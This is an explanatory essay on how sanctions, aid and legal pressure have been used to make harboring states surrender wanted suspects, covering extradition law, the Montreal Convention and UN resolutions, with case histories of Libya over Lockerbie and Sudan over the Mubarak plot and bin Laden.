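# Sanctions and other pressure on states that shelter wanted people, from Lockerbie to the Taliban and after

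## What it takes to make a state give up a suspect

Since 1992 the United Nations Security Council and several governments have used sanctions, threats of war, aid and the prospect of European Union membership to try to make states give up people they sheltered. Typically, someone commits a crime in one country, the suspects are in another, and the government there refuses to hand them over. On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. In November 1991 the Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, charged two Libyans. Both were in Libya, which did not deliver them for trial until 1999.

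A harboring state, or host, is a state in Libya's position, with a wanted person on its territory whom it has not handed over. Surrender means delivering him to a court or government that will try him. Most arguments between hosts and the states pressing them begin with the law, because it often gives the host a respectable reason to refuse.

### Extradition and the grounds for refusing it

The ordinary way to move a suspect across a border is extradition, the formal surrender of a person by one state to another for prosecution or punishment. Under an older doctrine, every state had to give up a wrongdoer or punish him itself. But according to Garcia and Doyle's *Extradition To and From the United States* (2010), by the late nineteenth century governments regarded surrender as at most a moral duty, and today a state has to extradite only where a treaty requires it.

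A host with no treaty can therefore refuse. The United States takes a similar position on requests it receives. According to the legal publisher Mondaq (2019), it will not extradite someone based on a multilateral convention alone if it has no bilateral treaty with the requesting country. In 1996 Congress made a narrow exception for foreigners who are not permanent residents and are charged with violent crimes against Americans abroad.

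Where an extradition treaty exists, it usually contains grounds for refusal. The act may not be a crime in both countries, the time limit for prosecution may have passed, or the suspect may face the death penalty in the country that wants him. Two other grounds matter more for suspects backed by a government.

Garcia and Doyle call a country's right to refuse to extradite its own nationals "probably the greatest single obstacle to extradition". The Law Library of Congress's *Law on Extradition of Citizens* (2013) lists Algeria, Brazil, China, Croatia and Cuba among the countries that refuse to extradite citizens, while Australia, Chile and Colombia generally allow it. Argentina lets the citizen choose trial at home instead. In Brazil and Croatia the ban was in the constitution, so a government that wanted to comply had to amend the constitution or find a way round it. A government that has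 other reasons for refusing can also cite the ban.

Extradition treaties also commonly make an exception for political offences. American courts apply it only to crimes committed during a violent upheaval, such as a war, revolution or rebellion, and as part of it. Many recent treaties narrow the exception further by excluding bombings, kidnappings and the murder of heads of state. Those exclusions help only between states that have signed such treaties, and a state that regards the suspect as a freedom fighter may well not have signed one.

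### Extradite or prosecute

Governments tried to close some of these gaps for attacks on aircraft. The International Conference on Air Law's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts Against the Safety of Civil Aviation* (1971), usually called the Montreal Convention, came into force in 1973 and covers anyone who destroys an aircraft in service or places a device on it that is likely to destroy it.

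A state that finds such a suspect on its territory must, if the circumstances warrant it, detain him or otherwise make sure he stays. It must immediately begin a preliminary enquiry. Once it has him in custody, it must notify the other states with a claim to try him, such as the state where the aircraft is registered. If the host state does not extradite him, Article 7 obliges it, "without exception whatsoever", to submit the case to its own authorities for prosecution. Lawyers call this rule "extradite or prosecute".

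The host can choose between extraditing the suspect and submitting the case to its own prosecutors. Submitting the case need not lead to a trial, because the prosecutors decide as they would in any ordinary serious case. Article 8 makes the offences extraditable but leaves extradition subject to the host's own law, so a ban on handing over nationals still applies. If the host extradites only under a treaty and has none with the state that wants the suspect, it may "at its option" treat the Convention as one.

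The Montreal Convention requires a state that does not extradite a suspect to submit the case to its own prosecutors. This seems sensible enough when the suspect has no ties to the host government, but it works badly when the suspects are the host's own officials, because the prosecutors then answer to the government under suspicion. Libya nonetheless relied on the convention when it refused to surrender the Lockerbie suspects, and it had a serious legal case.

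### What a Chapter VII resolution adds

The Security Council can override that case. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Council may determine that a situation threatens the peace (Article 39). It may then order measures short of force, including a complete or partial break in economic relations, transport and communications (Article 41). If it considers those inadequate, it may use military force (Article 42). Members must carry out the Council's decisions.

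The wording of a resolution matters. In January 1992 the Security Council adopted resolution 731, which "urges" Libya to respond fully to the British, French and American requests over Lockerbie and the bombing of a French airliner. On 31 March, acting under Chapter VII, it adopted resolution 748, which "decides" that Libya must now comply and that from 15 April all states must apply sanctions until the Council found that Libya had complied.

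Between the two resolutions, Libya had asked the International Court of Justice for an interim order to stop Britain from coercing it into surrendering the men (*Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention*, 1992). The judges refused by eleven votes to five. They reasoned that both countries had to carry out the Council's decisions, and that under Article 103 of the Charter this duty prevails over duties under any other treaty, including the Montreal Convention. This was only a preliminary finding, and the judges left open the resolution's final legal effect.

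Four judges in the majority said in a joint declaration that Britain and the United States had been entitled to ask for the suspects and Libya had been entitled to refuse, but that Libya lost this right when the Council adopted resolution 748.

A Chapter VII resolution takes away the host state's legal excuse. I suspect its effect on everyone else matters more, though that effect is harder to see in a courtroom.

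An embargo imposed by one government mostly diverts trade to other countries. Jentleson and Whytock note in *Who “Won” Libya?* that Italy's share of Libyan oil exports rose from 19 percent in 1980 to 33 percent in 1987, while the United States was cutting its own purchases. Resolution 748 required every state to apply the measures it imposed, regardless of conflicting contracts or treaties.

The Security Council depends on states to enforce its sanctions, and those that comply, the sanctions coalition, lose business as a result. Under Article 50 of the UN Charter, a state that sanctions have put in economic difficulty has the right to consult the Council about a solution, but no right to compensation. A state sheltering a suspect can therefore reasonably hope that some members of the coalition will tire of complying.

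### Four outcomes that pass for success

Sanctions of this kind are a form of coercive diplomacy, which means using threats, sanctions or limited force short of war, often together with offers, to make a state change what it does. Following the political scientist Robert Art, Jentleson and Whytock count coercive diplomacy as a failure if the coercing state has to fight a full-scale war, even if that state ends up with everything it wanted.

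Success is harder to define. Surrender puts the suspect before a court, but expulsion only makes him leave, and he may carry on from somewhere worse, as Osama bin Laden did after he left Sudan for Afghanistan in 1996. A trial at home may satisfy the extradite-or-prosecute rule without convincing anyone abroad if the judges depend on the government. The threat may also end without the suspect leaving, if the host restrains him or stops supporting his organisation.

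In resolution 748, the Security Council demanded that Libya meet the requests for the suspects and cease all terrorist action and all help to terrorist groups. During the 1990s Libya reduced its terrorism well before it gave up the suspects. Jentleson and Whytock report that the US State Department acknowledged a substantial fall in Libyan terrorism while Libya was still refusing to hand over the two men. Someone mainly concerned with preventing further attacks could call that a success, even though Scottish prosecutors still had nobody to try. Any overall success rate, such as the 32 percent that Art and Patrick Cronin calculated for a set of coercive diplomacy cases, depends on which aim is used to judge each case.

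### A rule for the host's decision

It helps to have a rough model of the choice as the host sees it. Jentleson and Whytock argue that coercion is most likely to work when the costs of refusing and the benefits of complying together outweigh the benefits of refusing and the costs of complying. Applied to a wanted person, and with some allowance for doubt, that gives a simple rule. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms. The host surrenders the suspect if

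qS + rB > V + L

where:

- S is what the host stands to lose if the pressure continues;
- q is the chance that the pressure holds;
- B is the reward on offer for surrender;
- r is the chance that the other side pays it;
- V is what the guest is worth to the host;
- L is the cost to the host of being seen to yield, including whatever a trial might reveal about its own part in the crime.

Suppose that S = 10, q = 0.8, B = 4, r = 0.25, V = 3 and L = 7. These numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. The left side is 8 + 1 = 9 and the right side is 3 + 7 = 10, so the host refuses.

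In the next case, the coalition weakens and q falls to 0.6, but the terms improve. The host has more reason to expect the reward (r = 0.75), and a less humiliating form of surrender lowers L to 4. The left side is 6 + 3 = 9 and the right side is 3 + 4 = 7, so the host surrenders the suspect even though the pressure on it is weaker than before. The table also shows what happens if only one of the two terms improves.

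| Case | q | r | L | qS + rB | V + L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coalition, poor terms | 0.8 | 0.25 | 7 | 9 | 10 | Refuses |
| Weaker coalition, both terms better | 0.6 | 0.75 | 4 | 9 | 7 | Surrenders |
| Weaker coalition, only the reward more credible | 0.6 | 0.75 | 7 | 9 | 10 | Refuses |
| Weaker coalition, only the loss of face smaller | 0.6 | 0.25 | 4 | 7 | 7 | Tie; no surrender |

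Under the original terms, the host gives way only if q is above 0.9, but the improved terms lower that threshold to 0.4. Better terms can therefore make up for a good deal of lost pressure, at least with these numbers.

The rule assumes that surrendering the suspect stops the pressure. If the host expects sanctions to continue whatever it does, because it believes the other side wants the government gone, S drops out of the calculation. This is one reason Jentleson and Whytock treat the line between changing a government's policy and changing the government as crucial. Similarly, the reward, B, counts only if the host cannot get it without surrendering anyone.

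The terms also affect one another. A public ultimatum may convince the host that the pressure will hold, but it may also make yielding more humiliating. In the first case above, raising q from 0.8 to 1 brings the left side to 11, which would be enough if L stayed at 7. If the ultimatum also raises L to 9, the right side becomes 12 and the host still refuses. The sociologist Johan Galtung pointed out in 1967 that economic pressure can at first unite a country behind its leaders, which would also make refusal more likely.

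A rule like this can explain too much, because once a host has surrendered someone, it is always possible to say that L must have fallen. The rule is useful only where separate evidence shows that a term changed before the decision did, for example a new venue for the trial or a trading partner that stopped complying.

It also treats the host as a single actor with one set of costs and benefits, but governments are often divided. Sanctions may ruin importers while smugglers and the security services profit from them. Jentleson and Whytock call elites "transmission belts" when their interests lead them to pass outside pressure on to the leadership, and "circuit breakers" when they block it. The same sanctions can produce opposite decisions, depending on which of these groups the ruler needs in order to stay in power.

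Some host governments cannot hand over the suspect. He may live in a region that the government does not control, or have more armed men than the local police. More pressure then penalizes the government for something it cannot do, and may weaken the forces that would have to make the arrest.

Finally, some rulers do not treat the guest as something to bargain over. If a ruler believes that his religion or honour forbids him to hand over a man under his protection, there may be no value of V that describes his position, and a larger S or B may not bring him any closer to agreeing. Outsiders will find it hard to tell such a ruler from one who is holding out for better terms, since both will say they are acting on principle.

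## Libya refuses to surrender the Lockerbie suspects, 1988–1997

The Lockerbie bombing killed 270 people, including 189 Americans and 11 people on the ground. On 19 September 1989 another bomb destroyed a French airliner, UTA flight 772, over Niger, killing 171 people. Investigators linked Libyan intelligence officers to both bombings. American air strikes on Libya in April 1986 had failed to change its policy.

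According to Yahia Zoubir's *Libya in US foreign policy* (2002), Scottish and American prosecutors charged Abdel Basset Ali al-Megrahi, a senior intelligence officer, and Lamin Khalifa Fhimah, a former manager of Libyan Arab Airlines in Malta, over the Lockerbie bombing. France wanted six Libyans for the UTA bombing.

### The demands of November 1991

On 27 November 1991 the British and American governments jointly declared that Libya must:

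- surrender for trial everyone charged with the Lockerbie bombing;
- accept responsibility for the actions of Libyan officials;
- disclose all it knew of the crime, including the names of everyone responsible, and give full access to witnesses, documents and other evidence, including the remaining bomb timers;
- pay appropriate compensation.

Jentleson and Whytock list a fifth demand, that Libya renounce terrorism and prove by its actions that it had done so.

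Meeting the second and third demands would have amounted to confessing before any trial. Naming everyone responsible might have meant naming people close to Muammar Qaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969. Libya later brought a case at the International Court of Justice, where Judge Shahabuddeen pointed out that it could owe the compensation demanded only if the two men were guilty, which no court had yet decided.

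Surrendering the men was also risky because they might talk. Zoubir reports that the Libyans feared the suspects would blame Qaddafi himself. Ray Takeyh, writing for the Washington Institute when Libya gave the men up in 1999, said American officials had originally expected the suspects to reveal how Libya's terrorist networks operated, which would have justified further measures against the regime. The fear was reasonable, given that in March 1999 a French court sentenced six Libyans to life imprisonment for the UTA bombing, including Abdullah Senoussi, Qaddafi's brother-in-law and head of his security services.

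Jentleson and Whytock nevertheless regard the demands as limited because they did not require Qaddafi to leave power. By early 1991 President George H. W. Bush had suspended the covert effort to overthrow him. But according to Zoubir, who is very critical of American policy, the Libyans remained convinced that the United States wanted to remove the regime. Both accounts may be right, since the Libyans may not have known that Bush had suspended the effort, and American aircraft had bombed Qaddafi's family compound only five years earlier.

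### Libya's offers and why Washington refused them

Libya said that it had no extradition treaty with Britain or the United States and that the suspects could not get a fair hearing in Scottish or American courts. According to Zoubir, it proposed instead that they be tried in Libya, in a neutral country, or before Scottish judges at the seat of the International Court of Justice in The Hague. Qaddafi apparently also suggested that he might send the men to the United States if Washington restored normal relations.

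Qaddafi proposed a trial in a neutral country in March 1992. Jentleson and Whytock report that Libya had also privately approached two former American officials earlier that year: William Rogers, an undersecretary of state in the 1970s, and former senator Gary Hart. Libya seemed flexible about Lockerbie and its weapons programmes, but Rogers and Hart found little interest in Washington. Hart later wrote that the State Department had ruled out any discussions until Libya turned over the bombers.

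The official reason for refusing a trial in a neutral country was that the suspects should be tried where the crime took place. Britain also maintained that an impartial trial was impossible in Libya, which was a good reason to reject a Libyan court but not a neutral one.

Domestic politics probably mattered more. Many of the American dead were students returning from study abroad, and their families had great influence in Congress, where anti-Libyan bills passed with bipartisan support. Any president who bargained with Qaddafi would have had to defend the bargain to the families. Washington also had little reason to settle in early 1992, when the Security Council was moving towards binding sanctions and a Libyan offer could look like a way of delaying them.

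The United States and Britain eventually accepted a trial in the Netherlands, and Jentleson and Whytock see Qaddafi's 1992 proposal as part of the basis for it. It is unclear whether the same deal was available in 1992, because nobody tested how Libya would have responded if Washington had agreed. By refusing even to talk, Washington also gave Libya no reason to expect a reward for surrendering the men.

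### Resolutions 731 and 748

The Council began with *Resolution 731 (1992)*, which it adopted unanimously on 21 January. It condemned both bombings, deplored Libya's failure to respond and asked the Secretary-General to seek Libyan cooperation.

Ten weeks later the Council imposed sanctions through *Security Council resolution 748 (1992)*. The resolution passed with ten votes, one more than the required nine, and none against. Cape Verde, China, India, Morocco and Zimbabwe abstained. In November 1993 the Council added measures in resolution 883. The table sets out the main measures in both resolutions.

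| Target | Resolution | What states had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 748 | Refuse take-off, landing and overflight to aircraft travelling to or from Libya, except on approved humanitarian flights; close the offices of Libyan Arab Airlines |
| Aircraft and parts | 748 | Stop supplying aircraft, components, maintenance, airworthiness certificates and new insurance |
| Arms | 748 | Stop supplying weapons, military vehicles, paramilitary police equipment, training and technical advice; withdraw military advisers |
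| Diplomatic staff | 748 | Reduce the number and rank of staff at Libyan missions and control the movements of those who stayed |
| Airline business | 883 | Stop transactions involving Libyan airlines |
| Government funds | 883 | Freeze Libyan state assets abroad, but let Libya bring home its revenue from oil and farm exports |
| Oil industry | 883 | Stop exporting a wide range of oil and gas equipment to Libya |

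Resolution 748 also set up a committee of all fifteen Council members to examine violations, approve humanitarian flights and hear from countries hurt by the sanctions. The Council was to review the sanctions every 120 days.

### Libya's case at the International Court of Justice

Libya argued that the Montreal Convention allowed it to prosecute the men itself. On 3 March 1992 it sued Britain and the United States separately at the International Court of Justice. It claimed that it had met all its obligations under the convention and that Britain and the United States were breaching theirs by pressing it to surrender the men. It also asked the Court to declare that the two governments must stop threatening it with force.

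The International Court of Justice finished hearing Libya's requests for interim measures against Britain and the United States on 28 March, and the Security Council adopted resolution 748 three days later. On 14 April, the day before the sanctions took effect, the court refused the request against Britain because of that resolution. It also refused the request against the United States.

The judges disagreed about how far the Council could override a right under a treaty. Judge Shahabuddeen thought that Libya had an arguable case for interim measures but that resolution 748 had made its treaty rights unenforceable. He saw the conflict as one between two sets of Libyan obligations, not between the Court and the Council. The Council had justified acting on the grounds that suppressing terrorism in which states take part is essential to international peace and that Libya's failure to respond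 was itself a threat.

Libya denied that the Council could use Chapter VII. Green Left's *Libya replies to Security Council* quotes the Moroccan foreign minister, Abdellatif Filali, who agreed that the dispute did not threaten international security. The Charter leaves that judgment to the Council, though it does seem a stretch to call a refusal to extradite two men a threat to peace more than three years after the bombing. If any state could escape sanctions by disputing that judgment, Chapter VII would have little force.

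In his dissent, Judge Bedjaoui treated the extradition of the two men as a legal dispute for the Court and Libya's responsibility for terrorism as a separate, political dispute for the Council. He wrote that Libya's rights deserved protection but that resolution 748 had "annihilated" them. He accepted the resolution as binding because the Court had to presume it valid at that early stage, and he left for later the question of whether the Council had acted within its powers.

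Two judges who voted against Libya would have preferred other grounds. The acting president, Judge Oda, worried that relying only on resolution 748 implied that the Court might have contradicted the Council had it ruled a few weeks earlier. He would have refused Libya's request because Libya had sued under the Montreal Convention, whereas a state's right not to extradite its own nationals comes from general international law. Judge Ni noted that the convention allows six months for arranging arbitration, and Libya had sued after six weeks.

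On 27 February 1998 the International Court of Justice announced that it would hear Libya's case on its merits. It assessed its jurisdiction as of the day Libya sued, four weeks before resolution 748, so the resolution could not remove that jurisdiction. The sanctions had been in force for almost six years, and the governments behind them now faced the possibility that the Court would rule on whether the sanctions were legal. The parties later discontinued the case, so the Court never decided whether the Security Council had exceeded its powers.

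### Why the Council left oil sales alone

Bill Clinton had promised the Lockerbie families tougher sanctions during his 1992 presidential campaign, and by March 1993 his administration was seeking a worldwide embargo on Libyan oil. The European governments refused, saying they depended on Libyan oil. According to *Libya* (2018), a review by former State Department sanctions official Richard Nephew, the country supplied 21.6 percent of Italy's imported oil and gas, 10.8 percent of Germany's, 7.6 percent of Britain's and 5.5 percent of France's.

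Those figures support the Italian case much better than the French one. Zoubir notes that oil was plentiful at the time and that French and Italian companies were planning large investments in Libya, so commercial interest probably mattered as well as dependence. France had lost an airliner and was seeking Libyan suspects too, but its companies still wanted Libyan contracts.

Resolution 883, adopted on 11 November 1993, was a compromise. It restricted the supply of oil equipment to Libya and froze state funds, but Libya could still sell its oil and spend the proceeds. *Sanctions Against Libya Could Downgrade Production Capacity* (1993), published in the oil-industry newsletter MEES, predicted little immediate effect on exports but a gradual loss of production capacity. Oil production instead remained steady throughout the period, although refineries had to use inferior and more expensive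 spare parts.

The Council also offered Libya relief from the sanctions. According to Nephew, it could suspend and then end them if Libya handed over the suspects in both bombings for trial and renounced terrorism. Suspension stops sanctions from applying without ending them. The difference mattered to Libya because ending them required a new Council decision, which Britain, France and the United States could each veto. Zoubir reports that the Libyans expected Washington to block that decision even if they complied, which would have made the offer worth little to them.

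When resolution 883 took effect in December 1993, some diplomats expected even tougher UN measures to follow, according to Patrick Crow's *Watching Government* column (1993) in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. Instead, in 1996 the United States acted without the Security Council by passing the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act, which threatened to penalise foreign companies that invested more than $40 million in Libya's oil sector. The European Union responded by forbidding its companies to comply. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that the act weakened the multilateral support on which the pressure depended.

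### What the sanctions cost Libya

Libya's economy did badly in these years. Jentleson and Whytock report that gross domestic product fell by 30 percent in 1993, that growth averaged less than 1 percent a year from 1992 to 1998, and that unemployment reached 30 percent. Inflation went as high as 50 percent in 1994. Nephew cites an estimate that consumer prices rose by 200 percent between 1992 and 1997 while salaries stayed fixed, so that a salary bought only a third as much by the end.

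The two growth figures are hard to reconcile. If output fell by 30 percent in one year, it must have grown by roughly 6 percent a year in the other six for the average to be just below 1 percent. One figure may be in dollars and the other adjusted for inflation. Either way, the 30 percent figure is weak evidence of the sanctions' effect, especially because resolution 883 took effect only in December 1993.

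Much of the damage also predated the UN sanctions. Libya's annual oil revenue fell from $21 billion in 1981 to $5.4 billion in 1986, mainly because the price of oil collapsed. Nephew cites Meghan O'Sullivan's finding that Libya did worse than other oil exporters hit by the same shock, largely because of mismanagement. Takeyh, writing for the Washington Institute, likewise blames nationalisation, expensive subsidies and the destruction of the business class, followed by a botched liberalisation that brought inflation, unemployment and corruption.

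Oil accounted for about 72 percent of Libya's economy and 93 percent of government revenue, according to a 2006 World Bank assessment. The proportions may have been somewhat different in the 1990s, but sanctions that spared oil sales clearly left most of the government's income intact. With steady production and little new investment, the economy might well have stagnated even without sanctions.

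The sanctions probably did most of their harm by discouraging investment. Oil companies hesitated to sign long-term exploration contracts while the dispute continued, and the Libyan government put more money into reserves in case the Council imposed further measures. These losses are difficult to measure because they consist largely of projects that never started. Libyan officials later claimed that sanctions had cost the country more than $30 billion. If they meant the seven years of UN sanctions, that is over $4 billion a year. This seems high for measures that left oil exports untouched, and the officials had an interest in giving a large number.

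The political scientist Lisa Anderson, quoted by Nephew, thought the sanctions at first probably helped the regime by distracting Libyans from its mismanagement. Later, shortages encouraged smuggling, and senior officials speculated in currency and laundered money, which fed domestic opposition. Qaddafi also faced discontent in the army. After an apparent coup attempt in 1993, the authorities arrested an estimated 2,000 dissidents and executed six senior officers.

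## Sudan under UN sanctions and the expulsion of Osama bin Laden, 1994–1996

In August 1994 Sudan, not yet under UN sanctions, handed France one of the world's most wanted men, Ilich Ramírez Sánchez, a Venezuelan known as Carlos the Jackal. He had organised attacks in Europe for Palestinian and other groups in the 1970s and 1980s and had been living in Khartoum. Sudanese security men seized him and passed him to French agents, who flew him to Paris without an extradition hearing. In 1997 a French court sentenced him to life imprisonment for murdering two counter-intelligence officers and an informer in 1975.

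It is still unclear what Sudan got in return. French officials denied that there had been a bargain. According to press reports, Sudan received satellite photographs of rebel positions in the south and French help with its creditors. Either would have been useful to a government fighting a civil war and unable to pay its debts, but nobody has produced documents to prove that Sudan received either.

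The Sudanese government had little to lose by giving up Carlos. He was a secular revolutionary who had lost most of his patrons when the Cold War ended, while the government had taken power in a 1989 coup backed by an Islamist party, the National Islamic Front. A trial was unlikely to embarrass the government, since the murders took place fourteen years before the coup. The next men whom foreign governments wanted from Sudan were Islamists, and a trial might have exposed Sudanese officials.

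### The three men wanted for the attempt on Mubarak

On 26 June 1995 gunmen ambushed the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak, in Addis Ababa, where he had come for a summit of the Organization of African Unity (OAU). He escaped unhurt. The attackers belonged to al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya, an Egyptian Islamist organisation. Ethiopia put three suspects on trial and asked Sudan to hand over three more. According to an Ethiopian report summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Calls on Sudan to Extradite Suspects in Attempted Assassination* (1996), Sudan's security services and leadership took part in the plot.

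Sudan denied involvement. Years later Hassan al-Turabi, who had led the National Islamic Front, said in interviews broadcast after his death in 2016 that two senior Sudanese officials had been involved. His account fits Ethiopia's but is not conclusive, because he had fallen out with both men by then.

Sudan could not use the legal arguments Libya had used over Lockerbie. Its extradition treaty with Ethiopia dated from 1964, and the suspects were Egyptians, so it could not cite a ban on extraditing its own nationals. Sudan instead said it was willing to extradite the men but could not find them.

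In September and December 1995, the OAU asked Sudan to hand over the suspects. Ethiopia then took the case to the Security Council, which adopted three resolutions in less than seven months.

| Resolution | Date in 1996 | Vote | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1044 | 31 January | Unanimous | Called on Sudan to extradite the three men and stop supporting terrorism; imposed no sanctions |
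| 1054 | 26 April | 13 to 0; China and Russia abstained | Repeated the demands under Chapter VII and imposed diplomatic sanctions from 10 May |
| 1070 | 16 August | 13 to 0; China and Russia abstained | Approved a ban on Sudanese aircraft but left its starting date for later |

*Security Council resolution 1054 (1996)* required states to cut the number and rank of Sudanese diplomats on their territory and to restrict visits by Sudanese officials and soldiers. The Council also asked international organisations not to hold conferences in Sudan. Sudan could still trade, borrow and buy arms.

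Ethiopia had wanted an arms embargo and a ban on the international flights of Sudan Airways, which it accused of carrying terrorists and their weapons. According to the UN Security Council's *3660th Meeting* (1996), the record of the April debate, Ethiopia's ambassador complained that the Council had sacrificed principle to expediency. The South Korean ambassador, who voted in favour, called the measures symbolic rather than substantive. The American ambassador said they were too weak to change Sudan's policy.

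Enforcement was patchy too. By 10 July only 40 of the UN's 185 members had told the Secretary-General what they had done to carry out the sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to Security Council resolution 1054 (1996)* (1996). Fifteen of them reported acting on both the diplomatic and the travel restrictions. Many of the others had no Sudanese embassy whose staff they could reduce.

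### Why the air ban never took effect

Part of the explanation is that Egypt, whose president had nearly died, did not want severe sanctions. Its ambassador told the Council in April that Egypt had refused any measure that would harm the Sudanese people or endanger Sudan's unity and territorial integrity. An arms embargo would have weakened the Sudanese army against the southern rebels. Egypt was probably also protecting its own interests, because it depends on the Nile for almost all its water and had long opposed the creation of another state upstream.

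In August, Egypt, Botswana and Guinea-Bissau nonetheless sponsored the air ban. In *Security Council resolution 1070 (1996)*, the Council told states to refuse take-off, landing and overflight to aircraft registered in Sudan or belonging to its government or Sudan Airways. But it put off for 90 days any decision on when the ban would start and how it would work. The American and Egyptian ambassadors both described the resolution as a "wake-up call", according to the UN Security Council's *3690th Meeting* (1996).

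Russia had proposed a study of how the ban would affect ordinary Sudanese, and objected that the Council had not carried one out. The Indonesian ambassador voted for the resolution but worried that sanctions on Sudan Airways' foreign flights would also disrupt its domestic services, including the transport of relief supplies. In a November letter that the UN Security Council (1996) circulated, Sudan similarly argued that the airline brought in medicines at reduced rates, served refugees and aid agencies, and linked remote regions to the rest of the country.

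Sudan had an interest in exaggerating the damage. Foreign airlines could have gone on flying to Khartoum, as Ethiopia had pointed out in April when arguing for a narrower ban. The United States also promised that humanitarian relief would continue. Still, relief flights to parts of Sudan with few roads were hard to replace, and the Council had no estimate of how many people depended on them. The 90 days passed, and the Council never set a date for the ban to take effect.

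### Nobody tested whether Sudan had the men

Sudan's account changed little. It said that one suspect had landed at Khartoum airport immediately after the attack, and that Sudan had given Ethiopia his landing card. Ethiopia, it said, then presented the card as evidence of Sudanese involvement. According to Sudan, Ethiopia sent the suspects' details about a month after the attack, and by then the man had had time to leave.

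The second, Mustafa Hamza, gave an interview in the Afghan province of Kunar, which the newspaper *Al-Hayat* published on 21 April 1996, five days before the Council voted on sanctions. He said he had been in Afghanistan for eight months and that Sudan had nothing to do with the attack. If he was telling the truth about when he arrived, he had left Sudan before the OAU first asked for him.

*Letter dated 24 June 1996 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (Yassin, 1996) gave the Council Ethiopia's description of the third man, which included no photograph or real name. Ethiopia described him as a thin, married Egyptian of about 34 who wore a Casio watch on his left wrist. An earlier Ethiopian letter had referred Sudan to Hamza and another fugitive for his full identity. Sudan concluded that the third man did not exist.

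Sudan's critics had good reasons for doubt. On 14 March a Khartoum newspaper had predicted that the suspects would appear in another country and declare Sudan innocent, and a month later Hamza did roughly that. Egypt said the paper was close to Sudanese security officials. Sudan replied that it was privately owned and that the editor had refused to name his sources. The American ambassador accused Sudan of smuggling the three men out and said Hamza had only recently arrived in Afghanistan.

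Sudan asked for a UN fact-finding mission, help from Interpol and a joint search with Egyptian and Ethiopian officers. It said it got no answer about the joint search. Sudan may have been bluffing, but accepting one of these offers would have been a fairly easy way to find out. A UN envoy did visit the region after resolution 1044. He heard accusations from Sudan's neighbours but did not meet the suspects Ethiopia was trying in secret. Ethiopia also said it had evidence it could not disclose for security reasons.

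The Council had promised to judge Sudan's compliance on "the facts established by the Secretary-General", but his July report established very few. It repeated the Council's finding that the three men were in Sudan and Sudan's statement that it could find no trace of two of them and did not know who the third was, but did not resolve the disagreement. Meanwhile, the Afghan foreign minister had written to Sudan that Hamza had been seen in territory held by the Taliban, the Islamist movement then fighting his government. The Afghan government had its own reasons for linking the Taliban to a wanted man.

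The states that voted for sanctions disagreed about what Sudan had to do if the suspects had left. France said that the Council could require Sudan to extradite suspects only if they were on its territory. Germany said that a host could not escape its obligations by letting suspects leave, and Britain wanted Sudan to supply evidence that would help get them extradited from elsewhere. The German and British view is better policy, since otherwise any host could comply by sending the suspect abroad. But the disagreement meant Sudan could not be sure which steps would end the sanctions. Russia warned that the broader demands, such as living in friendship with all neighbours, were so vague that the Council could keep Sudan under sanctions indefinitely.

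Press reports later placed Hamza in Iran, which apparently sent him to Egypt in about 2004. What happened to the other two is unclear.

### Bin Laden leaves for Afghanistan

Osama bin Laden, a Saudi from a rich construction family, had organised Arab volunteers in the Afghan war against the Soviet Union. In Sudan he ran businesses and kept a following of former fighters. The Council's resolutions did not name him, and no court had publicly charged him. He left Sudan on 19 May 1996, nine days after the diplomatic sanctions took effect.

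Three governments wanted bin Laden out of Sudan. Saudi Arabia had revoked his citizenship in 1994, Egypt blamed Sudan for sheltering its violent opponents, and the United States wanted to break up his organisation. The US 9/11 Commission reported that Sudanese officials began asking foreign governments in February 1996 what would ease the pressure on Sudan. The UN had just passed resolution 1044 but had not yet imposed sanctions, so fear of what might follow probably mattered more than the later restrictions on diplomats.

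The journalist Kathy Evans reported in June 1996 that bin Laden had flown out of Sudan on his own jet with several wives, his children and 20 fighters. His departure followed a meeting in Jeddah between the Sudanese president, Omar al-Bashir, and King Fahd of Saudi Arabia. Nobody seemed sure where he had gone, and newspapers reported sightings in London, Ethiopia, Somalia and Afghanistan. An American intelligence official told Evans that every Western government would like to talk to him.

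Sudan presented the expulsion as compliance with the UN. In a letter of 31 May circulated by the UN Security Council (1996), Sudan said it had admitted bin Laden as an investor and had asked him to leave after "certain countries" raised doubts about his links. In June it reported that 37 Egyptians had also left, along with all the "Afghan Arabs", the foreign veterans of the Afghan war. It had also tightened its visa rules.

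Sudan gained very little from expelling bin Laden. Three months later the Council approved the air ban, and Sudan's ambassador complained that it had answered his country's cooperation with a threat of more sanctions. In November 1997 the United States imposed a trade embargo. The Jewish Virtual Library's *State Sponsors of Terrorism* says that the expulsion followed three UN resolutions, but the third came after bin Laden had left. The Council had not named him, and Sudan had not handed over the three people it had named, either because it kept them or because it had lost them.

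Bin Laden lost more from the expulsion, at least at first. According to the 9/11 Commission, Sudan cancelled the registration of his main companies and put some of them up for sale, and he left much weaker. He had to rebuild his finances and find new protectors. The Taliban did not yet control Jalalabad, in eastern Afghanistan, when he landed there, but they captured the city in September 1996 and became his hosts.

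### Did Sudan offer him to the United States?

Fatih Erwa, a Sudanese defence official in early 1996, later claimed that he had offered to hand bin Laden over to the United States. The 9/11 Commission found no credible evidence of such an offer. It reported that the American ambassador, Timothy Carney, had instructions only to press Sudan to expel bin Laden, and had no legal basis to ask for more because there was no indictment.

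The Commission did find that Sudan had offered to send bin Laden to Saudi Arabia if the Saudis would pardon him. The Saudis refused to take him back. Some people in the later debate seem to have confused this offer with the one Erwa described.

American officials added to the confusion over whether Sudan had offered to hand over bin Laden. Samuel Berger, then President Clinton's deputy national security adviser, said in 2001 that the FBI had not thought it had enough evidence to indict bin Laden in 1996, so the administration had hoped that Saudi Arabia would take him. Clinton said in a 2002 speech that he had not brought bin Laden to the United States because there were no grounds for holding him, which seemed to imply that he could have done so. He later told the Commission that he had misspoken and that Sudan had never made the offer. Carney argued in the *Washington Post* in 2002 that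 the United States had neglected Sudanese offers to cooperate against terrorism, but this does not establish that Sudan offered to deliver bin Laden.

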